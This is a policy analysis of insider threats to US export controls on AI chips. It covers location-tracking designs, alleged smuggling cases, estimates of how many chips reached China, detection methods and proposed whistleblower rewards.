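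Industry and lawmakers have disagreed about whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. His account is plausible, though, because Nvidia was already offering tracking software. Two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* say that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way.

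CSET found timed checks more cost-effective than physical inspections but recommended adding a small number of inspections.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia said it was developing optional software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia-run servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The software became Fleet Intelligence, a free service that also monitors temperature, power use and faults. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States and would keep checking customers' sites after shipment (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

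The service monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, possibly fewer than the 115,000 or more that US officials think have reached China. Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement. It has not said how it will enforce the rule or penalise customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The customer installs the software on each server and could leave some servers out. Nvidia would notice only if someone there compared the chips that report with the chips it sold. The service's attestation feature works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so it does not cover the A100s, H100s and H200s in the Lui and Tampa cases. A buyer that claims to want servers for its own use, as Flying Tiger allegedly did, might not count as a neocloud.

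### The people each design must trust

| Role | False result they could produce | Design feature that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Key holder | Another device passes as the exported chip | Chips create their own keys, and several people must approve each use of the master key |
| Firmware signer | A chip reports a false state or ignores an expired licence | Several organisations approve each update, and outsiders can examine the code |
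| Reference server operator | A distant chip appears close | Servers under separate control must agree |
| Registry employee | A false owner or address becomes the approved one | A second person confirms each change, and nobody can erase old entries |
| Repair technician | A working chip leaves the records as broken | The manufacturer confirms the returned chip's identity before closing its record |
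| Inspector | A missing chip passes an inspection | The chip must answer a new challenge during the visit |

A timed check measures the distance to whatever device holds the chip's key, so a copied key can defeat it. If someone moved a chip to China but left a device with a copy of its key in Kuala Lumpur, the replies would still arrive on time. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying the chip by characteristics of its hardware instead, and report up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests.

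An insider at the factory might copy a chip's key without attacking the finished chip. If each chip created its own key and never released it, no employee could make a copy. But someone would still have to certify that the key belonged to a genuine chip, and a false certificate could let a fake chip pass the checks.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that a device accept a firmware update only if enough of the parties named in advance have authorised it. A bribed engineer at one organisation would then need accomplices at others. The paper also describes rollback protection, which makes a device refuse outdated firmware. This would stop an insider from restoring an old, properly signed version with a known flaw.

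The operator of a single reference server could falsify a location check. In the Singapore example, changing a recorded time from 30 milliseconds to 6 would reduce the fibre limit from 3,000 km to 600 km and appear to rule out China. Requiring a fast reply to a second server near Kuala Lumpur, run by another organisation, would make this much harder. O'Gara and colleagues cite a protocol that tolerates a certain share of corrupted landmarks.

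In Nvidia's system, by contrast, one company controls the master certificate, runs the timing servers and judges the attestation results. Its staff may do this honestly, but the company earns money from the sales being checked. An outside body could run some of the servers and keep its own copy of the results.

Registry and repair staff are harder to constrain because their jobs require them to change records. Companies sell used servers, move them between buildings and scrap them, so a false entry can look routine, as container collections with stolen codes did at Antwerp and Rotterdam. Repairs are a particular problem because a chip that stops replying to location checks may simply be broken. O'Gara and colleagues discuss limiting which chips can work together as a group, but leave open how to safely add replacements for broken hardware.

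Inspectors would still have to visit data centres that stay off the internet for security reasons. Making each machine sign a challenge would expose dummy servers, but site managers warned in advance could bring in real machines for the day. Rehman objects that the Act's word "periodic" does not require surprise visits, and says that nuclear inspectors make random ones.

Another insider is the employee who decides why a check failed. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips failed on a given day, staff would have 1,000 cases to explain, most of them probably caused by network faults or repairs. The employee could hide a diversion by marking the diverted chips' failures as a network problem, without using a cryptographic key. The March text of the Act allows a "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before the company must report. Companies could limit this employee's power by closing a case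 only after the chip sends a new signed reply or a second person visits the site.

### The 2022 theft of Nvidia's signing certificates

In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and then leaked two of the company's code-signing certificates and their private keys. Windows uses such certificates to check which company produced a program. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and security researchers soon found malware that carried the signatures. Lapsus$ openly offered to pay employees of large companies for access, but there is no public evidence that an Nvidia employee helped.

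The stolen certificates were for Windows software, so they did not let anyone forge a chip's attestation. Microsoft has since made Windows 11 block known dangerous drivers by default. Since June 2023, industry rules have required companies to keep the private keys for new, publicly trusted code-signing certificates in certified hardware, which makes the keys much harder to copy. An authorised employee could still misuse a key without copying it, so requiring a second person's approval remains important.

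### Where the design papers leave insiders out

One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is to exclude intentional security flaws "that would allow insiders to circumvent guarantees". They want outsiders to be able to audit the system and confirm that it works as expected. These measures address people who could corrupt a device's design or its updates. In their goals, Petrie and Aarne say much less about people who would keep ownership records or handle replacement parts, probably because the system is meant to verify how AI developers use their chips, not where the chips are.

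When discussing attacks on location checks, O'Gara and colleagues consider chip owners, hackers and internet providers that collude with them. They do not mention an employee who falsifies a landmark server's results, though the many servers and repeated measurements they recommend would also help against that.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss forged, reused and shared licences, but not genuine ones that a corrupt employee issues to the wrong owner. A chip could not detect this, because the signature would be valid. They describe who should issue licences as "primarily a policy question" and suggest that technology could help several parties share the task.

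### Privacy and misuse

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), Hoefer argues that chip tracking would create a new target for hackers and expose the locations of sensitive sites, and that smugglers could disable the signals or route them through other computers. Rerouting is less effective against timed, signed challenges, because a computer without the chip's key has to forward the challenge to the real chip, and the added delay makes the chip look further away. If smugglers disable the signals, a regulator can treat the silence as a reason to investigate.

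The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software location checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large-scale smuggling because someone would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This argument holds up better for attacks on individual chips than for insider attacks, because a registry employee or server operator might be able to falsify thousands of results at once.

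Hoefer's concern about sensitive locations is harder to answer. A timed check accurate to 20 miles reveals little about a known data centre, but a registry would contain exact addresses, which an employee could sell. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive design in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are together, without revealing where they are. This could expose the theft of a few servers. But the alleged smugglers moved servers in large batches, and machines that travelled to China together could keep passing the check.

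Hoefer also says tracking would burden honest companies more than smugglers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the November export rule had already added "an entirely new layer of compliance" for properly screened customers. He was more positive about Fleet Intelligence, which he said his company would adopt if it helped customers get approval.

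China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems. Nvidia denies this and told CNBC that "There is no kill switch" in the software, Vietnam Star reports. Nvidia has published the code that customers install so they can see what it collects, and says the code cannot change a server's settings. *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying the Act must not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts where a device will work.

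Those assurances would not cover a system of renewable licences. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make advanced chips verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Such a system would need the power to disable chips, which a government could use to pressure an ally or a company it disliked. A corrupt or coerced employee of the licence provider could also refuse renewals to an honest data centre. Requiring several parties to approve a refusal would reduce this risk, but give smugglers more time to use a diverted chip while the parties decided.

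## Human and technical attacks compared

The people accused of diverting AI servers allegedly got past the controls with false papers, staged visits and help from colleagues. Prosecutors have not accused any of them of copying a chip's key or faking a location check. No law required location verification on those servers, so the accused had no such check to defeat. People may still be an easier target than the technology, but these cases reveal little about what smugglers would do if they faced a location check.

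### The cases side by side

The table below shows who had access to what in each case, how they came to misuse it or make a mistake, and which control failed. For cases with several insiders, it lists those whose access mattered most.

| Case | Person and access | How it happened | Control that failed | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthmade | Manufacturers' staff who approved orders | Deceived by false end-user papers | Customer screening | Alleged; Lui pleaded not guilty |
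| Tampa | Raymond, a distributor who chose his buyers | Paid, through profit on sales | Distributor's check on its customer | Alleged; current status unclear |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Freight and customs staff who relied on labels and papers | Deceived by false descriptions | Export declaration | Admitted by Hsu and his company; alleged against others |
| Super Micro | Liaw and Chang, managers who could push orders through | Paid, through sales | Compliance review and company audit; result of the official check unclear | Alleged against both, and Liaw denies it; Sun, a contractor, admitted four counts |
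| Taiwan B300 | Nvidia and Super Micro managers who handled approvals | Paid, except Nvidia's manager, whose motive is unclear | End-user statement, site visit and head-office approval | Alleged; Nvidia's manager denies it; Lu, at the distributor, confessed |
| Megaspeed | Alice Huang, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive | Recruited, according to unnamed officials | None identified | No charges; China denies it |
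| Google | Ding, an engineer with chip files | Acted for private gain | Monitoring of file transfers | Convicted of theft; espionage convictions overturned; appeals pending |
| TSMC | Engineers with process files | Recruited by a former colleague | Limits on access to files | Convicted |
| ASML and NXP | An engineer with technical files | Had a contact in Russia; motive unclear | Limits on access to files | Convicted; he contested the charges |
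| Container ports | Staff who could see or change a release | Paid | Container release and inspection | Convicted, in one customs officer's case at first instance |
| US Navy | Beliveau, an investigator with case files | Paid | Secrecy of the investigation | Admitted; courts threw out nine other men's felony convictions |

The evidence gets weaker as the cases get closer to AI servers. Courts have convicted people of stealing chip technology and of helping drug traffickers. In the server cases, the firmest evidence is a few guilty pleas and a confession. Press accounts report no guilty plea or verdict for any employee of Nvidia or Super Micro.

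The controls that failed were more alike than the people involved. In most of the server cases, the seller accepted a document from the buyer, or a visitor saw a site the buyer had prepared.

### RAND's list of attack routes

An earlier study by RAND (2024), an American research institute, put human and technical routes to stealing an AI model's weights in a single list. Weights are the learned numbers that encode what a model can do. The study identified 38 routes in nine categories, including stolen passwords, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers. It drew on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, who also helped score how feasible each route was for five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states.

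RAND's "Human Intelligence" category contains five routes. Three of them match ways to turn an insider: bribes (paid), extortion (pressed) and candidate placement (placed). The other two involve leverage over an organisation and access that the organisation itself has approved. RAND puts social engineering (tricking people) under stolen credentials, so a deceived employee appears in a different part of the list from a bribed one, although both may give an attacker the same access.

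RAND also notes that many of its categories include insider threats. The experts disagreed widely about how feasible human intelligence attacks were, and much less about ordinary hacking. But they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the list to 44 routes for stealing the techniques behind AI models. The study's participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including the weakest. That result may not carry over to hardware, because an engineer can reveal a technique in conversation, but stealing a server requires physically moving it.

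People play a larger part in chip smuggling than in the theft of model weights, because somebody has to sell, release and carry the hardware, whereas a hacker can copy weights from another continent. Location checks would make more of RAND's technical attack routes relevant to smuggling, because they add keys, firmware and servers that a smuggler could attack.

### Comparing the two routes

The payments to port workers suggest that bribes can be cheap compared with what they buy. Technical tools vary more in price. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device, and uses $500,000 as an example of what a serious flaw in Chrome might cost. A large smuggler could afford that, since it is less than the price of two H100 servers. There is no established public price for extracting the key from an Nvidia chip.

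Prices like these are a less reliable guide to what attacks cost states. RAND points out that a government with trained teams and existing tools pays much less for one more attack than the full cost of developing it. The same is probably true of an intelligence service that already employs recruiters.

Human attacks usually need less specialised skill than technical ones. The alleged Super Micro scheme was still a large undertaking, and everyone involved had to keep quiet. A technical attack might need only a few people, but they would be hard to find, and the chip's manufacturer might already employ some of them.

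The number of chips an attack affects depends more on its target than on whether the attack is human or technical. Someone who extracts one chip's key can impersonate only that chip, while a stolen firmware signing key could affect every chip that accepts firmware signed with it. Insiders' reach also varies, since a site manager controls one building and a registry employee controls the records for many buildings.

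*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares two designs for metering a chip's use. One spreads the security circuits across thousands of small blocks, which provides redundancy but leaves each block physically exposed. The other puts them in one sealed processor, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Giving one careful employee sole control of a registry would also create a single point of failure.

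An attacker can use either a technical flaw or an insider repeatedly. A flaw remains useful until somebody fixes it, and RAND says that capable states maintain tools to exploit such flaws in several attacks. An insider remains useful until they leave, lose access or get caught. Insiders can also adapt, as Chang allegedly did when Super Micro's compliance staff raised new doubts, but they may demand more money or confess.

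Human schemes leave evidence with other people, including messages, payments and accomplices who may talk. According to the US House Select Committee on the CCP, the charges against ALX Solutions, a Californian front company, describe at least 21 shipments paid for by companies in Hong Kong and China rather than by the stated users. Deceiving a clerk leaves less evidence, because the file looks like that of an honest sale. Skilled hackers can be even harder to find, and RAND says that most advanced, persistent intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

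Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a visible sign, because being tamper-proof is too high a standard. That seems sensible, but it depends on someone looking for the sign and reporting it honestly.

A company can withdraw a corrupt employee's access in minutes, but it may need months to work out which records to distrust. The employee's replacement can take a bribe too, so requiring a second approval fixes more than a dismissal does. A manufacturer can correct a technical flaw in firmware with an update, but not one in the silicon of chips it has already sold. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If a design of that kind had a basic flaw, replacing the hardware could take years as well.

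### How many chips reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, gives the most detailed public estimate of how much was smuggled into China by the end of 2025: 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. It corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, or roughly 58,000 eight-chip servers. This chip count is about four times the US officials' figure of at least 115,000.

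Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. The first counts chips at the points where they leave legal channels, using allegations from indictments and news reports. These range from a student with six chips to the Super Micro case with about 80,000, and total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

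The second adjustment matters most. If investigators and reporters find 80 per cent of smuggled computing power, the true total is a quarter larger than what they have found, but if they find 10 per cent, it is ten times as large. Epoch AI's median assumption is about 25 per cent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60. This method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

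The other method starts from sellers inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers and a typical volume of about 200 to 12,000 chips each. This method's median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The final estimate combines the results of both methods and gives more weight to the first.

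The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but both rest on thin evidence. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the alleged total in the first method. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's apparently missing chips went to China. For Super Micro, Epoch AI assumes that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion were diverted. Prosecutors have specified only $510 million, although they also say that most of the servers went to China.

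The second method draws heavily on CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that these data were "patchy and likely unreliable". It estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The three estimates are fairly close, but they share assumptions and should not count as independent confirmations.

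Comparing countries' trade records is a different way to check for smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but trade figures can also differ because countries record origin and value differently.

Counting only chips named in documents gives a far smaller figure. C4ADS (2026) found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. It also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

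None of these figures shows what share of the chips depended on insiders. A Shenzhen seller's offer of 200 chips doesn't show who signed the export papers, and a gap in trade statistics doesn't identify who made the false declaration. Super Micro accounts for half of the alleged total in Epoch AI's list, but that is one unproven case and doesn't establish that insiders were behind half of all smuggling. The share also depends on who counts as an insider. If deceived employees count, nearly every diverted server involved one, because somebody honest usually sold it or let it through. The share could be far lower if only willing insiders count.

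### Why prosecutions are a skewed sample

Court cases describe only the schemes that somebody discovered and could prove. Suppose smugglers used false papers 100 times and bribed officials 100 times. If investigators discovered 30 of the false-paper schemes and five of the bribes, false papers would look six times as common as bribes in court cases, even though smugglers used both equally often.

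Which smuggling schemes are discovered depends on the method of detection. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers while inspecting goods at Kuala Lumpur airport (The Standard, *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*). An inspection like that can find smuggled servers if the officer is honest, but it will miss a shipment that a corrupt officer has already cleared. Schemes with many participants are also more likely to be discovered, because they generate more messages and involve more people who might confess.

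Slow investigations skew the picture further. The charges against Lui, over alleged exports in 2023 and 2024, came too late for the list of allegations that Epoch AI published in April 2026. Other schemes from those years may still be under investigation.

Prosecutors also choose cases they can win. A forged end-user statement is good evidence of intent, while a licensing officer who approved a doubtful buyer can claim an honest mistake. State operations may be missing from the public record altogether. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public.

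Epoch AI's adjustment for undetected smuggling uses one overall detection rate, so it can correct the total but not the mix of methods. Correcting the mix would require a separate rate for each method, and nobody has published such rates.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented percentages, that a tracking system has a 1 per cent chance of technical defeat in a given year. It also depends on five people in trusted roles, perhaps a key holder, a firmware signer, a server operator, a registry employee and an inspector, each with a 2 per cent chance of being compromised. Any single failure is enough to hide a diverted chip, and the failures are independent.

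The chance that all five people are sound is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4 per cent, so the human part of the risk is about 9.6 per cent. Adding the technical part gives:

total risk = 1 − (0.99 × 0.98⁵) ≈ 10.5%

Perfect technology would reduce the total only to 9.6 per cent. If two people had to approve every action in each role, a smuggler would need to compromise both. The chance of that is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent, for each pair, and the human risk across all five roles falls to about 0.2 per cent. The total would then be about 1.2 per cent, most of it technical.

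This result assumes that the two people in each pair are compromised independently, which is not true if they collude. The second person might have a 50 per cent chance of being compromised once the first is, perhaps because they are friends or the first manages the second. Each pair would then fail 1 per cent of the time, and the human part would rise from 0.2 to 4.9 per cent. If the second person always follows the first, the human part returns to 9.6 per cent, so the extra signature adds no protection.

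The Taiwan case shows how assuming that insiders are compromised independently can badly underestimate the risk. Prosecutors accuse people at Nvidia, Super Micro, the distributor Albatron and the data-centre company Chief Telecom of helping with one order. If four such people each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being compromised, all four would be compromised in one of every 6.25 million orders on average. The alleged scheme is much less surprising if a buyer who needed all four companies looked for a willing person in each, or if one participant recruited the next.

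Honest reviewers can fail together as well if they rely on the same evidence, as the offices that approved the Taiwan sale allegedly did.

### Does tracking remove insider risk?

Location tracking would make some insiders much less useful to smugglers. A sales manager's assurance that a buyer had installed its servers would matter less if the manufacturer could check the servers' location remotely.

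Tracking would not remove insider risk, because the power to hide a diversion would pass to people such as registry employees and key holders. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many such people there are and whether anyone checks their work. Tracking also does little to stop an engineer from photographing a design.

Tracking can still be useful even if insiders sometimes compromise it. In the illustrative example, the weaker version of the system still works about 90 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's median assumption is that only about a quarter of smuggled computing power is currently detected. The 90 per cent figure is invented and the two figures measure different things, but a system that insiders can corrupt could still improve on a 25 per cent detection rate.

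Tracking may help most where inspectors have the least freedom. According to a congressional letter about chipmaking equipment, quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, verification visits in China need the authorities' advance permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and take place under escort. A timed challenge to a legally exported H200 would not require a visit, although the Chinese authorities could block the connection.

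The benefit depends on officials keeping the older checks. If tracking is added to end-user statements and visits, a smuggler has to defeat all three and may need accomplices in unrelated organisations. If BIS cut its visits because a registry showed every chip in place, smugglers would need fewer accomplices.

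## How insiders are caught and deterred

By mid-November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the joint government statement that Legal 500 summarises. Investigators could build these cases only after someone noticed that something was wrong. The available remedies are mostly meant to make that first sign more likely to appear, or harder for an insider to explain away.

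### What exposed the schemes

People with no known part in the sale exposed some schemes. In 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*. IAPS also says Huawei used front companies to obtain from TSMC more than 2.9 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. According to Lawfare, the research firm TechInsights uncovered those sales when it found that a Huawei chip appeared to come from TSMC's factories. TSMC then told the US authorities, but millions of chips had already reached China.

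| Case | First known sign | Who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan B300 | False export papers or a missing permit | Coast guard or customs officers |
| Megaspeed | Suspicious activity | Commerce Department staff |
| Singapore servers | Anonymous tip | Unknown informant |
| TSMC dies for Huawei | Signs of TSMC manufacture in a Huawei chip | TechInsights |
| Google | Uploads from China | Google |
| TSMC trade secrets | Irregularities at the company | TSMC |
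| Super Micro | Not public | Not public |

The officials and TechInsights worked outside the companies that handled the sales, so no sales manager could overrule them. IAPS treats the Singapore tip as evidence that insiders will come forward, but a competitor could have sent it. Google and TSMC discovered the thefts themselves. Ding evaded detection at Google for a year, but he had not erased the network logs that held the evidence. Super Micro's compliance staff also raised doubts, but they worked for the same company as the managers who allegedly answered those doubts with false leases.

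Camera footage, financial records and confessions mostly helped investigators after they already had a suspect. Google checked its entrance cameras only after it had started investigating Ding. Cameras also filmed two men allegedly relabelling dummy servers before a US inspection, but public information doesn't show when investigators obtained the recording.

Financial records could have given an earlier warning, at least to Earthmade's bank, which could see the payments from shipping companies. Evidence from cooperating defendants usually comes last, because few people confess before they are caught. These defendants can explain who knew what, which is hard to prove from documents, but they also have a reason to blame others.

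### Checks inside the seller

A company can separate sales from compliance by making sure that nobody who gains from an order can lift a hold on it. The alleged pressure on Super Micro's compliance staff shows why this matters, but nobody has published a comparison of diversion at companies with and without this separation. The separation adds salary costs and delays some legitimate orders.

Nvidia's November reforms only partly separate oversight from management. The new chief compliance officer will report partly to the board, but the chief security officer and a new vice president for national security risk assessments will report to Jensen Huang, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised "deep integration" between compliance and teams including sales, as quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national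 security, export control compliance programs*. Working closely with sales could help compliance staff hear about a doubtful buyer sooner, as long as the sales team has no say over compliance staff's pay or decisions.

Two-person approval requires a smuggler to deceive or corrupt a second employee. It failed in the Taiwan case, where four offices approved the order based on one site visit. A second reviewer needs separate evidence from an independent source. Calling Chief Telecom's project manager would have reached Tsai, one of the accused, who denies the charges, but the billing department might have revealed that Flying Tiger was not paying rent. An hour of a reviewer's time costs almost nothing compared with an order worth millions of dollars, but the expense adds up for a company that sells many single servers. The company could save money by requiring a second review only above a minimum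 order size, provided that it totals each buyer's orders so that nobody can avoid review by splitting a large one.

Matching orders to power capacity is probably the cheapest of these checks, and it might have stopped the Taiwan order. A letter from the electricity company would be better evidence than one from the buyer. But a buyer could show the same two-megawatt hall to three manufacturers and order a full set of servers from each. To catch this, BIS or another body would have to compare orders across sellers, which would require competitors to hand over sales data.

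### Inspections that are hard to stage

An unannounced visit gives a site manager less time to prepare, and rotating inspectors makes it harder to cultivate one of them, as Leonard Francis cultivated Navy officers. The drawback of rotation is that an officer who has spent three years in Malaysia knows the language, the local companies and the customs service better than a newcomer.

American officials also cannot enter a foreign data centre at will. A sales contract or licence could oblige the buyer to accept visits at a day's notice, though the host government might still insist on being told. In a day, a buyer could move a few real servers into a hall but probably could not build thousands of replicas. Sending two officers on every visit would make bribery harder, but with the same staff BIS could make only about half as many visits.

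Inspectors could use rough location data to choose where to go. Tang and Tran report that experts in their working group valued a signal accurate to a few hundred miles for identifying chips that have gone silent or appeared in the wrong country. The main weakness is near borders, where such a rough signal would flag some legitimate chips and miss some diverted ones.

At the site, the inspector should check that machines work, and does not have to test them all. Suppose that a share *f* of the servers are dummies and the inspector tests *n* of them, chosen at random from a large number. The chance of finding at least one dummy is:

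1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one server in ten is a dummy, 29 tests give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and if half are dummies, five tests give a 97 per cent chance. At 15 minutes each, 29 tests would take just over seven hours. Boxed servers would take longer, because someone has to unpack them and connect them to a suitable power supply, and BIS might need to send a technician. The inspector must also choose which machines to test, because the site manager would otherwise pick ones that work.

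### Warnings about foreign intelligence

A counter-intelligence briefing teaches employees how to recognise a recruitment attempt and whom to tell. INSA finds that awareness of these attempts is much lower at universities and small businesses than at defence contractors with security clearances. It says no single US agency is in charge of the problem and suggests the FBI take charge. It also warns that smaller organisations may find background checks and insider-threat programmes too expensive, and recommends public money for them. That could matter for AI hardware, since small resellers and data-centre companies handle many of the sales. A briefing can't help if the company's owner is the smuggler, and INSA does not measure how many recruitments its proposals would prevent.

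### Lessons from nuclear security

Nuclear facilities have dealt with insider threats much longer than chip companies. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, drew lessons from past insider attacks in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem, that colleagues will act on red flags, or that insiders always work alone. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984, so having a second guard did not protect her. Bunn and Sagan also advise against relying on any single measure, because insiders learn how each one works.

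A Russian theft illustrates that last point. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the Luch research institute near Moscow, where he worked. He took a little at a time and stayed within the losses the institute's accounting allowed. Police caught him by chance at a railway station when they arrested acquaintances of his for a different theft. Taiwan's coast guard may also have found the false papers in the B300 case by chance.

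Servers should be easier to account for than uranium. Some uranium sticks to pipes and equipment, so a plant has to tolerate small gaps in its records, but a company can count servers one by one. But Nvidia's general counsel indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen up to 50 missing Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. A smuggler who learned of such a tolerance could take fewer chips than it allows from one site after another.

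Other differences make nuclear material easier to guard than chips. Nuclear guards try to keep material inside a fence, while a chip company ships its products to customers, some of whom are strangers in other countries. A nuclear plant can also search its workers at the gate and vet them for years, which Nvidia can't do with the staff of a Malaysian data centre. But the theft of one server is much less serious than the theft of enough uranium for a bomb, so inspectors of AI hardware can check samples and accept that they will miss a few machines.

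The evidence behind the nuclear lessons is also limited because Bunn and Sagan studied failures, which show how a safeguard can fail but not how often it works.

### Rewards for reporting

An insider's colleagues often see more than an inspector can. Wang, the Super Micro sales manager, allegedly discovered the Taiwan scheme and took a share instead of reporting it. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would offer people in that position a reward for reporting.

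The bill would let the Commerce Department pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of any fine it collects because of their information. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. If a whistleblower's information had led to the $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, the award would have been between about $25 million and $76 million. Even a $1 million fine would earn the whistleblower $100,000 to $300,000, more than Wang's alleged bonus of about $84,000.

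Foreigners could claim awards, which matters because most diversion happens abroad. The bill excludes from awards federal employees doing their jobs and people on certain US blacklists, including the Entity List. It forbids employers to punish whistleblowers, and a worker who lost her job for reporting could sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, though Commerce could require their names before paying them. Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open a formal investigation.

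Compliance and internal audit staff would face an extra restriction. They generally could not collect an award for what they learned at work until 120 days after raising it with a supervisor or a senior legal or compliance officer. A large diversion could be over by then, since $510 million worth of servers allegedly left for China in a few weeks. There are exceptions for when staff reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation and for conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm", though the second fits fraud better than smuggling. Staff could still report at once and keep their protection against retaliation, but they might lose the award.

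The Senate passed this version on 20 May 2026. The House bill, as introduced, would pay only when the collected fine exceeds $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, while the Senate's text has no such minimum. In early December, Eastland named three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the defence package, and this bill was not among them. If the House does not pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

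Its model is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties in a decade, according to IAPS. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records awards of more than $60 million to 48 people. Awards vary greatly from year to year, and totalled $600 million in 2023 and $255 million in 2024, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts*. IAPS cites research suggesting that the programme has reduced fraud in financial reports and deterred insider trading, but it calls the evidence tentative.

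Critics worry that large rewards will attract false or opportunistic reports, and the SEC's experience partly supports them. Of the roughly 27,000 tips it received in 2025, about 12,000 came from two people, who had sent about 14,000 the year before. Everyone else sent around 15,000 tips in 2025. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* gives 11,000 for each of the previous two years, so the mass submissions do not seem to have driven other people away. But reviewing them takes staff time, and BIS already has more leads than it can handle.

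Supporters reply that a liar gains nothing, because the government pays only from fines it has collected. The bill also requires anyone seeking an award to submit information under penalty of perjury, and lets Commerce bar people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible. The SEC barred five claimants in 2025 and refused awards to 275.

The reply is weaker against a person who tells the truth but delays reporting so that the violation, and so the fine, will grow. The SEC cut eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Commerce would have to consider timeliness when setting an award, and it could treat late reports severely, as the SEC does. Some companies also fear that employees will go straight to the government, but IAPS notes that three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first tried to report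 internally.

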